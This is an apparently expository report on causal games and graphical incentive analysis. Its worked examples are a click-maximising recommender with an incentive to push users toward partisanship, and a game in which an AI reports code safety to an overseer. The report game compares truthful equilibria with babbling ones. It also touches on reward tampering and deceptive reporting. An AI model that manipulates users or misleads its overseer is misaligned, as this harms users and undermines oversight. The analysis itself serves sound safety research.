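# Incentives in causal games: how they depend on the equilibrium, and what that means for AI oversight guarantees

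## Drawing an AI and its overseer as players in one game

A causal game is a graph that models several decision-makers acting in one environment. Its nodes are variables, some determined by chance and others chosen by the players. Its arrows show which variables affect which others and what each player sees before acting. AI safety researchers already use the single-player version, called a causal influence diagram, to study what a system trained to maximise some objective would have an incentive to do, such as learn a certain fact or change its users' opinions. With only one agent, they can often tell from the arrows whether such an incentive is possible, without knowing any probabilities or payoffs.

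But an AI system and its human overseer are players in a game, because the AI's best action depends on how the overseer will react, and the overseer's reaction depends on how they expect the AI to behave. A game can have several equilibria (stable combinations of behaviour) under the same rules and payoffs, and the AI can have an incentive in one equilibrium but not in another. It is then unclear how far a safety guarantee can still rely on the graph, and working that out takes tools from both probability theory and game theory.

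### Bayesian networks and d-separation

A Bayesian network is a compact way to write down a joint probability distribution over many variables. Each variable is a node, and the arrows between nodes never form a loop. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists how likely each of the node's values is for every combination of its parents' values. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it.

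Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, explains this with an example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the modern theory of causal graphs. The season affects whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains. Sprinkler and rain both affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. Multiplying the five tables gives the probability of any complete situation:

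Pr(season, sprinkler, rain, wet, slippery) = Pr(season) · Pr(sprinkler | season) · Pr(rain | season) · Pr(wet | sprinkler, rain) · Pr(slippery | wet)

With four seasons and yes-or-no values for everything else, an unrestricted joint distribution takes 63 independent numbers to specify, while the network takes 17. The network needs fewer because some arrows are missing. For example, there is no arrow from season to slippery, because the season makes the pavement slippery only by making it wet.

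Missing arrows also mean that some variables carry no information about others, and d-separation (the d stands for "directional") is the rule for identifying them. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) explains the rule in terms of tracing paths. The method is to look for a path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and check whether any node along it blocks information. Whether a node does so depends on how the arrows meet there.

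In a chain such as rain → wet → slippery, the ends are connected until someone observes the middle. Rain makes the pavement more likely to be slippery, but once someone knows the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't change how likely it is to be slippery.

A fork, such as sprinkler ← season → rain, behaves the same way. A running sprinkler is evidence of summer, and so of dry weather, but once the season is known, the sprinkler gives no further information about rain.

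A collider, such as sprinkler → wet ← rain, does the opposite and blocks the path until someone observes the middle variable. Suppose the sprinkler is on with probability 1/2, it rains with probability 1/2 independently of the sprinkler, and the pavement is wet if at least one of them happens. Before anyone looks at the pavement, knowing whether the sprinkler was on doesn't change the chance of rain. Once the pavement is known to be wet, the chance of rain is 2/3. If the sprinkler was also on, the chance drops back to 1/2, and if it was off, rain is certain. Statisticians call this "explaining away". It also happens when the observer sees only a consequence of the collider, such as people slipping.

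Two variables are d-separated, given what has been observed, when every path between them is blocked. A path is blocked if it contains an observed middle node of a chain or fork, or a collider where neither the collider nor anything downstream of it has been observed. D-separated variables are independent in every distribution that fits the graph. Variables that aren't d-separated are dependent in at least one such distribution, though perhaps not in the one at hand. The graph can therefore rule out a dependence but can't establish one, and every graphical test for incentives has the same limitation.

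### Adding decisions, payoffs and more players

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two additional kinds of node. A decision node has no probability table, because an agent chooses those probabilities. A utility node holds a number, and the agent wants to maximize the expected sum of its utility nodes.

An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the parent before deciding, whereas an arrow into any other node means that the parent is an input to the child's probability table. The agent's choice can depend only on what it observes, so if a variable has no arrow into the decision, the agent does not see that variable.

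Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended this to games. In a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, each decision node and each utility node belongs to one of several agents. An earlier version with the same title (Koller and Milch, 2001) opens with a dispute between neighbours. Alice wants a sea view from her planned patio and considers poisoning the tree in Bob's garden that blocks it. Bob cannot see whether she has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice later decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing. The diagram represents what each neighbour knows when making a decision by which arrows lead into that decision's node.

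The older way to draw such a game is as a tree that branches at every chance event and every choice. Koller and Milch give the example of *n* landowners along a new road, each of whom has private information about their own plot and sees only what has been built just to the north. The tree for this game grows exponentially with *n*, while the MAID grows linearly. Koller and Milch wanted to compute equilibria faster. For questions about oversight, it is more useful that the MAID directly shows what each player knows at each decision, which a tree represents only by grouping branches.

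### Policies and Nash equilibrium

A decision rule fills the gap that a decision node leaves. For each combination of values the agent might observe, it gives a probability for each available action, so it has the same form as a conditional probability table. One agent's decision rules together make up its policy. A policy profile, written π, contains one decision rule for every decision of every agent. Put a whole profile into a MAID and what remains is an ordinary Bayesian network, in which every probability can be calculated. Agent *i*'s expected utility is then the expected sum of its own utility nodes:

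EUᵢ(π) = Σ E_π[U], summed over the utility nodes U that belong to agent *i*

A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected utility by changing its own policy while all the others keep theirs. For every agent *i* and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

EUᵢ(π) ≥ EUᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone else.

A hiring game shows how much this definition leaves open. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which introduced causal games, adapts it from the economics of signalling. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, knows which of the two they are, and decides whether to go to university. The firm's automated hiring system sees only whether the worker went, then offers a job or doesn't. The job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2.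 The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires every non-graduate. The worker gets 5, the highest payoff in the game, so has no reason to change. Neither does the firm, which gains 0.5 on average by hiring a worker of unknown temperament and loses 0.5 on average by rejecting one. In another equilibrium, everybody goes to university. The firm hires graduates and would offer a non-graduate a job with probability at most 3/5. Going gives a lazy worker 3 and a hard worker 4, while staying away would give either at most 3, so neither gains by deviating. The worker's average payoff is 3.5. Hammond and colleagues list a further equilibrium in which lazy workers stay away and hard workers go half the time, giving the worker 4 on average. The graph and payoff functions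 are the same in all three cases, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which outcome occurs.

Stricter definitions of equilibrium discard some Nash equilibria. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and of every part that can be solved separately. This excludes equilibria that rely on threats a player would not want to carry out.

### When the arrows are causal

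Nothing so far requires an arrow to point from cause to effect. Suppose a warning light usually comes on when a machine has a fault. A network with the arrow fault → light and one with the arrow light → fault can represent the same joint distribution, and either can be used to predict one variable from the other. But if the arrows are read as causal, the two networks differ on what happens when someone changes one of the variables. The second would wrongly imply that taping over the light might repair the machine.

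In a causal Bayesian network, setting a variable from outside replaces that variable's conditional probability table and leaves the other tables unchanged. For example, if a sprinkler runs mostly in summer, seeing it on makes summer more likely, but switching it on by hand does not, because that cuts the arrow from season to sprinkler.

Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever decision rules the players adopt. The arrows then support questions about interventions, such as what would happen if someone fixed a particular variable. A structural causal game replaces each probability table with a deterministic function and a separate source of noise, so it also supports counterfactual questions, such as what the firm would have done with a particular applicant had that applicant gone to university.

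*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of Pearl's causal theory and game theory. That seems a little generous. As Hammond and colleagues point out, a MAID treats the players' decisions much like interventions, but the paths between its other variables need not be causal. This matters for incentives, since whether an agent could gain by controlling a variable depends on what setting that variable would do. For this reason, Everitt, Carey and colleagues, who study a single agent in *Agent Incentives* (2021), need causal arrows for every incentive concept they define except the value of information.

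### The oversight diagram

The following diagram, constructed here as a running example, is about the smallest that includes both an AI and an overseer. It has five nodes. *State* (S) is a chance node for whatever the AI can see and the overseer cannot, such as whether code the AI has just written contains a security hole. *Report* (R) is the AI's decision about what to tell the overseer. *Choice* (C) is the overseer's decision to let the AI continue or to stop it. The other two are utility nodes, UA for the AI and UO for the overseer. Six arrows connect the nodes.

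| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S → R | The AI observes the state before writing its report |
| R → C | The overseer reads the report before choosing |
| S → UA | The AI's payoff may depend on the state |
| C → UA | The AI's payoff may depend on whether the overseer stops it |
| S → UO | The overseer's payoff may depend on the state |
| C → UO | The overseer's payoff may depend on whether the AI continues |

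The diagram has no arrow from State to Choice, so the overseer learns about the state only through the report. It also has no arrow from Report to either utility node, because the report affects utility only through the overseer's choice. The hiring game has the same information structure, with temperament in place of the state and university in place of the report, but it has an arrow from university to the worker's utility because attending university directly lowers that utility. If all six arrows in the diagram of the AI and its overseer are causal, the diagram is the graph of a causal game.

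Suppose the state is safe or unsafe and the AI reports either "safe" or "unsafe". The AI then has four deterministic decision rules: report truthfully, report the reverse, always write "safe", or always write "unsafe". The overseer also has four: continue only on "safe", continue only on "unsafe", always continue, or always stop. Together these make sixteen deterministic profiles. Hammond and colleagues prove that a MAID has at least one Nash equilibrium if no player ever forgets what it knew or did earlier. Here each player decides only once and has nothing to forget, so the game has at least one equilibrium whatever the payoffs, and it may well have more.

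In all of these profiles, State and Choice are d-separated given the report. Conditioning on the report blocks the chain S → R → C, and the other two paths are blocked because they run through the utility nodes, which are unobserved colliders. The overseer's choice therefore cannot carry more information about the state than the report does, whatever the payoffs and the players' policies.

What the report is worth to the overseer is another matter. On reading a report *r*, the overseer's probability for a state *s* should be

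Pr(s | r) = Pr(s) · πR(r | s) / Σ Pr(s′) · πR(r | s′), summed over all states s′,

where πR is the AI's decision rule. If the AI writes "safe" in every state, the rule cancels out and the overseer is left with the probability held before reading. If the AI reports truthfully, the overseer knows the state. Koller and Milch make the same observation about a card game in which one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. Seeing the bet is not enough. The second player also has to know the rule by which the first one bets.

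This model of oversight assumes that both players know which game they are in, including each other's payoffs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward note in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that MAIDs cannot in general represent players with different beliefs about the game, or about one another's beliefs. The basic model therefore excludes an overseer who is mistaken about what the AI wants, which is a worrying omission. Uncertainty that both players agree on is easier to include, by adding a chance node for the AI's type that only the AI observes.

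### Why start from the graph

If every table were filled in, we could compute the equilibria and check what the AI does in each. For a real system, most of the tables are missing. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes eliciting utilities as demanding even for human stakeholders, who can at least be interviewed. A trained AI may in effect pursue something other than what its developers rewarded, and nobody can read its policy as a decision rule from its billions of learned parameters.

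The people who build a system usually know what goes into it and what comes out, including which files the AI can open, which of its outputs the monitor receives and whether the stop command passes through anything the AI can modify. The arrows in a causal graph represent these facts. Everitt and colleagues argue that, in the single-agent setting, conclusions drawn from the graph hold even when the quantitative relationships are unknown, and that the causal structure often follows directly from how the designers set up the agent and its objective. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* notes that researchers have used such diagrams to study AI systems that tamper with their own reward function and recommenders that polarise their users, and to define honesty, deception and manipulation.

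The method has limitations, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A graph cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and it handles causal relationships that change over time poorly. The graph also has to be correct, including in the arrows it omits. In the oversight diagram, the claim that the overseer's choice can track the state no better than the report does assumes that the state affects the choice only through the report. If the overseer can also read the AI's tool logs, and the logs depend on the state, the claim fails.

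## Four incentive concepts for a single agent

If the overseer's behaviour is fixed in advance, the AI faces a single-agent decision problem. For this case, Everitt and colleagues define four incentives an agent can have concerning a variable. Value of information and value of control come from decision analysis, where they help people decide what to measure and what to influence. Everitt and colleagues added two that are closer to what a developer worries about. The response incentive concerns which variables an optimal agent's behaviour will depend on, and the instrumental control incentive concerns which variables the agent can gain by changing.

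### A recommender with numbers

The following example, constructed for this report, adds numbers to a recommender that Everitt and colleagues describe. The recommender shows a user either news or outrage, and its utility is the number of clicks. Half of all users start out moderate and half partisan. The recommender can't observe which type a user is, but it has a profile that identifies the type correctly nine times in ten. It also observes whether the user is on a phone or a laptop, which is unrelated to everything else in the example.

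News leaves opinions as they were. Outrage turns a moderate into a partisan a quarter of the time, and partisans stay partisan whatever they see. Clicks depend on the posts and on the opinion the user ends up with:

| Posts | User ends up moderate | User ends up partisan |
|---|---|---|
| News | 6 clicks | 4 clicks |
| Outrage | 2 clicks | 10 clicks |

In the graph, arrows run from original opinion to profile, and from profile and device to posts. Arrows also run from original opinion and posts to influenced opinion, and from posts and influenced opinion to clicks.

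A user who starts out moderate clicks 4 times on average when shown outrage (¼ · 10 + ¾ · 2) and 6 times when shown news. If the profile reads "moderate", news yields 0.9 · 6 + 0.1 · 4 = 5.8 clicks on average and outrage yields 4.6. If it reads "partisan", outrage yields 9.4 and news yields 4.2. The optimal policy is to follow the profile and ignore the device, which yields 7.6 clicks on average.

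### Wanting to know, and responding

The value of information of a variable X for a decision D compares two versions of the model. In one the agent observes X before deciding, and in the other it doesn't:

VoI(X) = max E_π[U] with the arrow X → D − max E_π[U] without it

Each maximum is over all policies π available in that version, and U is the sum of the agent's utility nodes. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines the value of information as this difference. Everitt and colleagues ask only whether the difference is positive. If it is, and the agent already observes X, they call that observation "material". X can't be downstream of the decision, because the agent would then have to see the effects of its choice before choosing.

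Without the profile, the recommender's best option would be to show everyone outrage, which would get 7 clicks on average. The profile is therefore worth 0.6 clicks. The device is worth nothing. Seeing the user's original opinion directly would raise the average to 8, so it is worth another 0.4 clicks.

A response incentive concerns what the decision actually depends on. A policy *responds* to X if there is some intervention do(X = x), and some setting ε of the model's random noise, for which

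D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε),

where D_x is the decision the agent would make after the intervention. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The policy stays fixed here while X changes, whereas value of information lets the agent choose a new policy for each version of the model. The recommender has a response incentive on the profile. It also has one on the original opinion, which it never sees, because changing a user's opinion usually changes the profile and so the posts.

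An agent can want to know something without being able to respond to it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer would like to know how many students will be ill but can't find out in time, so the number of ill students has value of information but no response incentive.

A variable can also have a response incentive but no value of information, which is easier to overlook. Everitt and colleagues consider a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their graph, race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects the grade through the quality of education. Race has no value of information because adding it to the inputs would not improve a prediction that already uses the school. It has a response incentive because if an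 applicant's race had been different, the school might have been different, and so might the prediction. If the university removes high school from the inputs, race loses its response incentive because it can no longer affect the prediction, but it gains value of information because adding it would now improve the prediction.

A decision is counterfactually unfair with respect to race if changing the applicant's race would have changed the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when race has a response incentive. In AI safety, however, a response incentive is often desirable, for example on an instruction to shut down.

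### Wanting control, and being able to exert it

X has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how X behaves as well as choosing its own policy:

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U_g]

Here g is a new function for X that can use only X's existing inputs, and U_g is the utility once g is in place. If the recommender could make every user partisan from the start, it would show them all outrage and get 10 clicks, so controlling the original opinion is worth 2.4. Controlling the influenced opinion is worth the same. Controlling the profile is worth only 0.4, because the recommender could at best make the profile accurate.

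The recommender can't change the opinion a user arrives with. Value of control doesn't account for this limitation, and Carey and colleagues object that it therefore overstates the incentives that shape a policy. For example, a chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program can't make that happen.

The instrumental control incentive covers only what the agent can influence. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual. X_d is the value X would take if the agent chose action d. U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, in a context where the agent has observed pa_D, if for every optimal policy π* some action d gives

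E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa_D].

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the copy that acts through X affects utility.

Suppose the profile is "partisan". The recommender shows outrage, and the expected number of clicks is 9.4. If the user still saw outrage but their opinion developed as if they had seen news, the expected number would be 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 2 = 9.2. The extra 0.2 comes from outrage changing the user's opinion, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinion.

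The recommender also has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions when the profile reads "moderate". It then shows news, and its expected clicks are 5.8, which would fall to 5.35 if opinions developed as they do under outrage. The recommender therefore benefits from leaving opinions alone. The definition requires only a difference in expected utility, so such an incentive need not mean an incentive to manipulate users' opinions.

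| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | 0.4 | 2.4 | Yes | No |
| Profile | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| Device | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Influenced opinion | Not defined | 2.4 | No | Yes |

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to manipulate by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. Influenced opinion then has no effect on utility, so the instrumental control incentive on it disappears. In this example, though, the redesigned recommender behaves exactly as the old one did. When the profile is "partisan", it still shows outrage, which has 9.2 predicted clicks compared with 4.2 for news. Moderates wrongly profiled as partisan therefore still see outrage, and a quarter of them still become partisan.

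The redesign changes what the recommender shows only when the clicks gained by changing opinions determine which option scores higher. With no profile and an audience that is one-third partisan, the old recommender would show outrage (6 clicks against 5.33 for news) and the new one would show news (5.33 against 4.67 for outrage).

So an agent can have a large and predictable side effect on a variable without having an instrumental control incentive on it. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), defines an "impact incentive" that also covers side effects. It is present when every optimal policy moves a variable away from the value it would have under some baseline policy.

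### Reading incentives from the graph

Everitt and colleagues give a test for each of the four incentives that uses only the graph. All but one of the tests depend on identifying useless observations. An observation X is *nonrequisite* if it is d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes:

X ⊥ U^D | Pa^D ∪ {D} \ {X}

Pa^D is the set of observations, and U^D is the set of utility nodes that the decision can affect. Deleting the arrows into D from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the graph.

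| Incentive on X | The graph admits it exactly when |
|---|---|
| Value of information | X is requisite once the arrow X → D is in the graph |
| Response incentive | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | The original graph has a directed path from D through X to a utility node |

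In the recommender's graph, every path from the device starts with device → posts. If the path continues to clicks or to influenced opinion, it is blocked because posts is in the conditioning set. If it goes back to the profile, posts is a collider, so conditioning on it lets information through, but the profile is also observed and blocks the path. The device is therefore nonrequisite.

The profile is requisite because the conditioning set does not block the path profile ← original opinion → influenced opinion → clicks. The original opinion is also requisite once it has an arrow into posts. After the arrow from device is removed, original opinion and profile still have directed paths to posts, so both admit a response incentive. Original opinion, profile and influenced opinion all have directed paths to clicks, so they admit positive value of control. Of the four variables in the earlier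 table, only influenced opinion lies on a directed path from posts to clicks.

A graph *admits* an incentive for a variable if the variable *has* that incentive in at least one model on the graph, where a model specifies all the probabilities and payoffs. A graph can therefore admit an incentive that is absent from a particular model. Suppose the profile were right 70% of the time instead of 90%. When it read "moderate", outrage would yield 5.8 clicks and news 5.4, so the recommender would show outrage to everyone. The profile would then have neither value of information nor a response incentive, although the graph would still admit both. With these payoffs, the same is true of every accuracy from 50% up to 75%.

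Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it. Carey suggests an argument like the one for d-separation, where variables that aren't d-separated are dependent in almost all models. The recommender example shows that this can't work in general for value of information or response incentives. At 70% accuracy, outrage would still be best for everyone if all the probabilities and payoffs changed slightly. Finding that the graph admits an incentive is therefore quite weak evidence that the agent has it.

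Negative results are much stronger. No choice of probabilities or payoffs on this graph can give the device any of the four incentives. A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model on the graph has that incentive. A test is complete if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone. If a complete test doesn't rule out an incentive, one has to know something about a model's probabilities or payoffs to tell whether the model has it.

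Even a sound test depends on how the modeller draws the agent. Carey, crediting Paul Christiano, gives the example of a Q-learning system, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the reward, the next state of the environment lies on the path from action to utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the utility node is the estimate, which the system computes from the current state and the action, the next state is not on the path and the test rules out the incentive. The physical system is the same in both cases, and any harmful effect on the next state could be just as finely tuned to the reward.

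### Why the tests are sound and complete

For value of information, suppose X is nonrequisite. Once the other observations and the action are fixed, the expected downstream utility is the same for every value of X. Any optimal policy can therefore be modified so that the agent always acts as if X had one particular value, without lowering expected utility. The modified policy doesn't need X, so the agent does just as well if X is hidden. Everitt and colleagues extend this argument to all nonrequisite observations at once and conclude that there is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite ones.

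Two more of the soundness proofs use this policy. A response incentive on X requires every optimal policy to respond to X. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, this optimal policy doesn't respond to X, so there is no response incentive. For value of control, suppose X has no directed path to utility in the minimal reduction, and give X any new function g. The changed model also has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. Under that policy X has no effect on utility, so the agent would get the same utility with X's old function and doesn't benefit from controlling X.

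The instrumental control test doesn't need such a policy. If there is no directed path from the decision through X to a utility node, either the decision can't change X or X can't change utility.

Proving completeness means constructing, for every graph that passes the test, a model with the incentive. For instrumental control, it is enough for each variable on the path to copy the one before it, so that utility equals the decision, which can be 0 or 1. The optimal decision earns 1, and if X behaved as though the decision had been 0, the agent would earn 0. For value of control, when the path avoids the decision, X is 0 by default and the variables after it copy its value through to utility, so setting X to 1 raises utility by 1.

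Value of information is harder to establish, because X and utility can be dependent without X being worth knowing. X might determine whether a fair bet is for 1 or for 10, which changes the spread of the payoff but not its expectation. Or it might determine a bonus that the agent receives whatever it does. Everitt and colleagues say theirs is the first correct proof that the test for value of information is complete, although its soundness had been known for two decades.

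The construction makes the agent guess a coin flip. If the path from X to utility has no colliders, X carries a copy of the flip, and the agent gets a utility of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 1 if it sees X and 0.5 if it doesn't.

If there are colliders, the model encodes the answer. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes this encoding in terms of random bits. In the simplest case, the path is X → W ← S → utility, and the agent observes W. Suppose X and S are independent fair coin flips, W records whether they differ, and the agent receives utility 1 for naming S correctly and 0 otherwise. Neither X nor W alone helps the agent, because X is independent of S and the coins are as likely to differ when S is heads as when it is tails. Together, X and W reveal S, so observing X as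 well as W raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

### Why information can't hurt a lone agent

The value of information is never negative in any of these models. Let Π⁺ be the set of policies available when the agent sees X, and Π⁻ the set available when it doesn't. Every policy in Π⁻ is also in Π⁺, as a policy that does the same thing whatever X turns out to be. The maximum over the larger set is at least as high as the maximum over the smaller one:

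max over Π⁺ of E_π[U] ≥ max over Π⁻ of E_π[U]

The agent can always ignore what it sees. This argument assumes that observing X does not itself reduce utility, that all the decisions serve the same utility, and that the agent chooses an optimal policy both with and without X, which requires the right probabilities. Suppose the recommender believes its profile is right 90% of the time, but the true figure is 70%. It will follow the profile and average 6.8 clicks, whereas without a profile it would have shown everyone outrage and averaged 7.

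The argument also assumes that every probability table and payoff function stays the same when the agent gains the observation. That is a safe assumption for a lawn or a coin, but Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the agent is better informed may behave more cautiously.

### More than one decision

The four tests apply to an agent that makes a single decision. Choosing a whole policy can be treated as a single decision, but then we can't tell which of the agent's actions an incentive belongs to. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore study one agent with several decision nodes. The agent may forget things, provided the graph is "soluble", meaning that the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can choose each decision rule optimally without knowing which rules it used earlier. An agent that remembers everything always satisfies this condition.

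Their test deletes nonrequisite arrows into decisions one at a time, and repeats because deleting one arrow can make another nonrequisite. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed the procedure in 2000 and proved it sound. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove it complete for chance variables, so an observation of one has positive value in some model exactly when its arrow survives.

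The coin-guessing construction no longer suffices for the proof. Suppose the agent sees a coin at its first decision and writes something in a record. At its second decision, it sees the coin and the record, and guesses the coin. It doesn't need to see the coin at the first decision, because it can guess correctly at the second without the record. The proof therefore adds a second task. There are two hidden bits, and at the second decision the agent sees only the one whose number is in the record. It gets a reward of 1 for giving a hidden bit's value and number, and another 1 if that number matches the coin. To be sure of the first reward, the agent has to give the number in the record. That number can match the coin every time only if the agent saw the coin at its first decision.

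The result does not cover observations of the agent's own past decisions. In the graph with arrows D → D′, D′ → U and D → U, the test keeps the arrow from D to D′. But the agent can choose D's value in advance, so it doesn't need to observe D when choosing D′.

Remembering an earlier decision can be valuable if that decision conveys information. Carey and colleagues give a case in which the agent sees a coin when making its first decision, sees only that decision when making its second, and earns 1 if the second matches the coin. The agent can copy the coin in its first decision, so seeing that decision later is worth 0.5. This graph isn't soluble, and earlier tests couldn't determine whether remembering the decision could be valuable. A more powerful test by Lee and Bareinboim (2020) applies to such graphs, and Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is needed across a wide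 class of them. They leave open whether the test as a whole is complete.

For response and instrumental control incentives, Carey proves a simpler result, which applies the single-decision test to one decision and treats all the others as chance nodes. If the test rules out an incentive, that incentive is absent whatever policy the agent follows at the other decisions. If it doesn't, whether the incentive is present can depend on those decisions. Carey's example is a lock that opens on 9-9, with a separate decision for each digit. There is an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if the first is 9, because setting the second to 9 then opens the lock, but not if the first is 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the second digit is. An optimal agent that sets both digits will enter 9 first, so the incentive will be present. If someone else sets the first digit, whether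 the incentive is present depends on their choice.

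## The same game with and without an incentive

In the lock example, the second digit could open the lock only if the first was already 9. A player's incentives in a game depend on the other players' choices in the same way, so we have to specify those choices, as an equilibrium does, before we can say what incentives the player has.

### Fixing the other players' policies

The following definition, constructed here, starts from a causal game and one of its equilibria, π. To find the incentives of agent *i*:

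1. Keep the decision rules that π gives to the other agents.
2. Turn each of their decision nodes into a chance node, with the decision rule as its probability table.
3. Delete their utility nodes. Nothing is downstream of a utility node, so this makes no difference to agent *i*.
4. Apply the single-agent definitions to what remains, which is a causal influence diagram with one agent.

An incentive that agent *i* has in the resulting diagram is an incentive relative to π. For example, the value of information of a variable X for agent *i*'s decision D is

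VoI_π(X) = max EUᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) with the arrow X → D − max EUᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) without it,

where each maximum is over agent *i*'s own policies π′ᵢ. The other agents' policies π₋ᵢ are the same in both terms, so nobody else adapts to what agent *i* can now see.

If agent *i* makes several decisions, the definitions of response incentive and instrumental control incentive also require fixing its other decisions. Everitt and colleagues mention that earlier work on single agents does this by assigning policies to the agent's later decisions. In the games below, each player decides only once.

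Hammond and colleagues do something similar without naming an equilibrium. They analyse an assistance game in which a human and a robot share the same reward, but only the human knows the preferences that determine it. They treat the earlier actions as already taken, which leaves a single decision by the robot, and then apply the single-agent tests. They conclude that the robot has a response incentive on the human's preferences, because those preferences affect a human action that the robot sees. However, the test shows only that the graph admits this incentive. If the human acted the same way whatever their preferences, the robot would learn nothing from the action and the incentive would be absent.

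More recently, *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to choose each action only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's approval of that action. The paper uses the single-decision test to show that such an agent has a control incentive on the state its action leads to and on the rewards for that step, but not on later states or rewards. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on all of them. The paper's diagram has only one decision, so the overseer's approval follows a fixed rule based on the state. That seems reasonable for a single training step. But if the overseer changes what they approve of after seeing how the agent behaves, they are a second player, and the fixed rule is at best their decision rule in one particular equilibrium.

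### The report game

The next example, also constructed for this report, adds numbers to the oversight diagram from the first section. The overseer sees the AI's report but not the state, which is safe with probability 0.6 and risky with probability 0.4. The AI reports either "safe" or "risky". Both players get 1 if the overseer lets the AI continue in a safe state or stops it in a risky one, and both get 0 otherwise. Since they want the same thing, the AI has no reason to deceive the overseer.

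In the truthful equilibrium, the AI reports the state correctly, and the overseer continues if the report is "safe" and stops if it is "risky". Both players always get 1, the highest possible payoff, so neither can gain by deviating.

In the random-report equilibrium, the AI tosses a fair coin before looking at the state and lets the coin determine the report. The overseer ignores the report and always continues, so both players get 0.6 on average. The overseer can't do better, because after either report the state is still safe with probability 0.6, and stopping would earn only 0.4. The AI can't do better either, because the overseer continues whatever it reports. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

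| | Truthful equilibrium | Random-report equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff to each player | 1 | 0.6 |
| Value of information of the report to the overseer | 0.4 | 0 |
| Overseer's response incentive on the state | Present | Absent |
| AI's response incentive on the state | Present | Absent |
| AI's instrumental control incentive on the overseer's choice | Present | Absent |

The value of the report is how much the overseer's payoff would fall if the report were hidden from them and the AI's policy stayed fixed. Without the report, the overseer's best option is to continue every time, which gives a payoff of 0.6. If the AI reports truthfully, an overseer who sees the report gets 1, so the report's value is 0.4. If the AI reports at random, the overseer gets 0.6 with or without the report, so its value is 0.

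If the AI reports truthfully, the overseer's only optimal policy is to follow the report. Changing the state would change the report, which would change the overseer's choice, so the overseer has a response incentive on the state. If the AI reports at random, the overseer's only optimal policy is to continue every time, so its choice doesn't depend on the report or the state.

The AI's incentives differ for a similar reason. If the overseer follows the reports, the AI's only optimal policy is to tell the truth, which requires it to respond to the state. It also has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's choice. When the state is safe, the AI writes "safe" and gets 1, but it would have got 0 if the overseer had chosen as they do after reading "risky". If the overseer always continues, their choice is the same after either report, so the AI can't affect its payoff through that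 choice.

The graph, the probabilities and the payoffs are identical in the two columns. The single-agent tests correctly show that the graph admits all four incentives, but they don't distinguish between the equilibria. Even if we know every number in the game, we can't tell whether the AI has an incentive to influence the overseer without knowing which equilibrium the players are in.

Some incentives are present only when communication fails. Seeing the state directly would be worth 0.4 to an overseer who gets random reports and nothing to one who gets truthful reports. An overseer who ignores the AI's reports therefore has good reason to inspect the code directly.

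These are not the only equilibria. In another, the AI reports the opposite of the truth and the overseer knows it, so both players get 1 and all four incentives in the table are present. There are also infinitely many equilibria in which the overseer always continues. Let *a* be the probability that the AI writes "safe" when the state is safe, and *b* the probability that it does so when the state is risky. Always continuing is optimal for the overseer as long as

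0.6*a* ≥ 0.4*b* and 0.6(1 − *a*) ≥ 0.4(1 − *b*).

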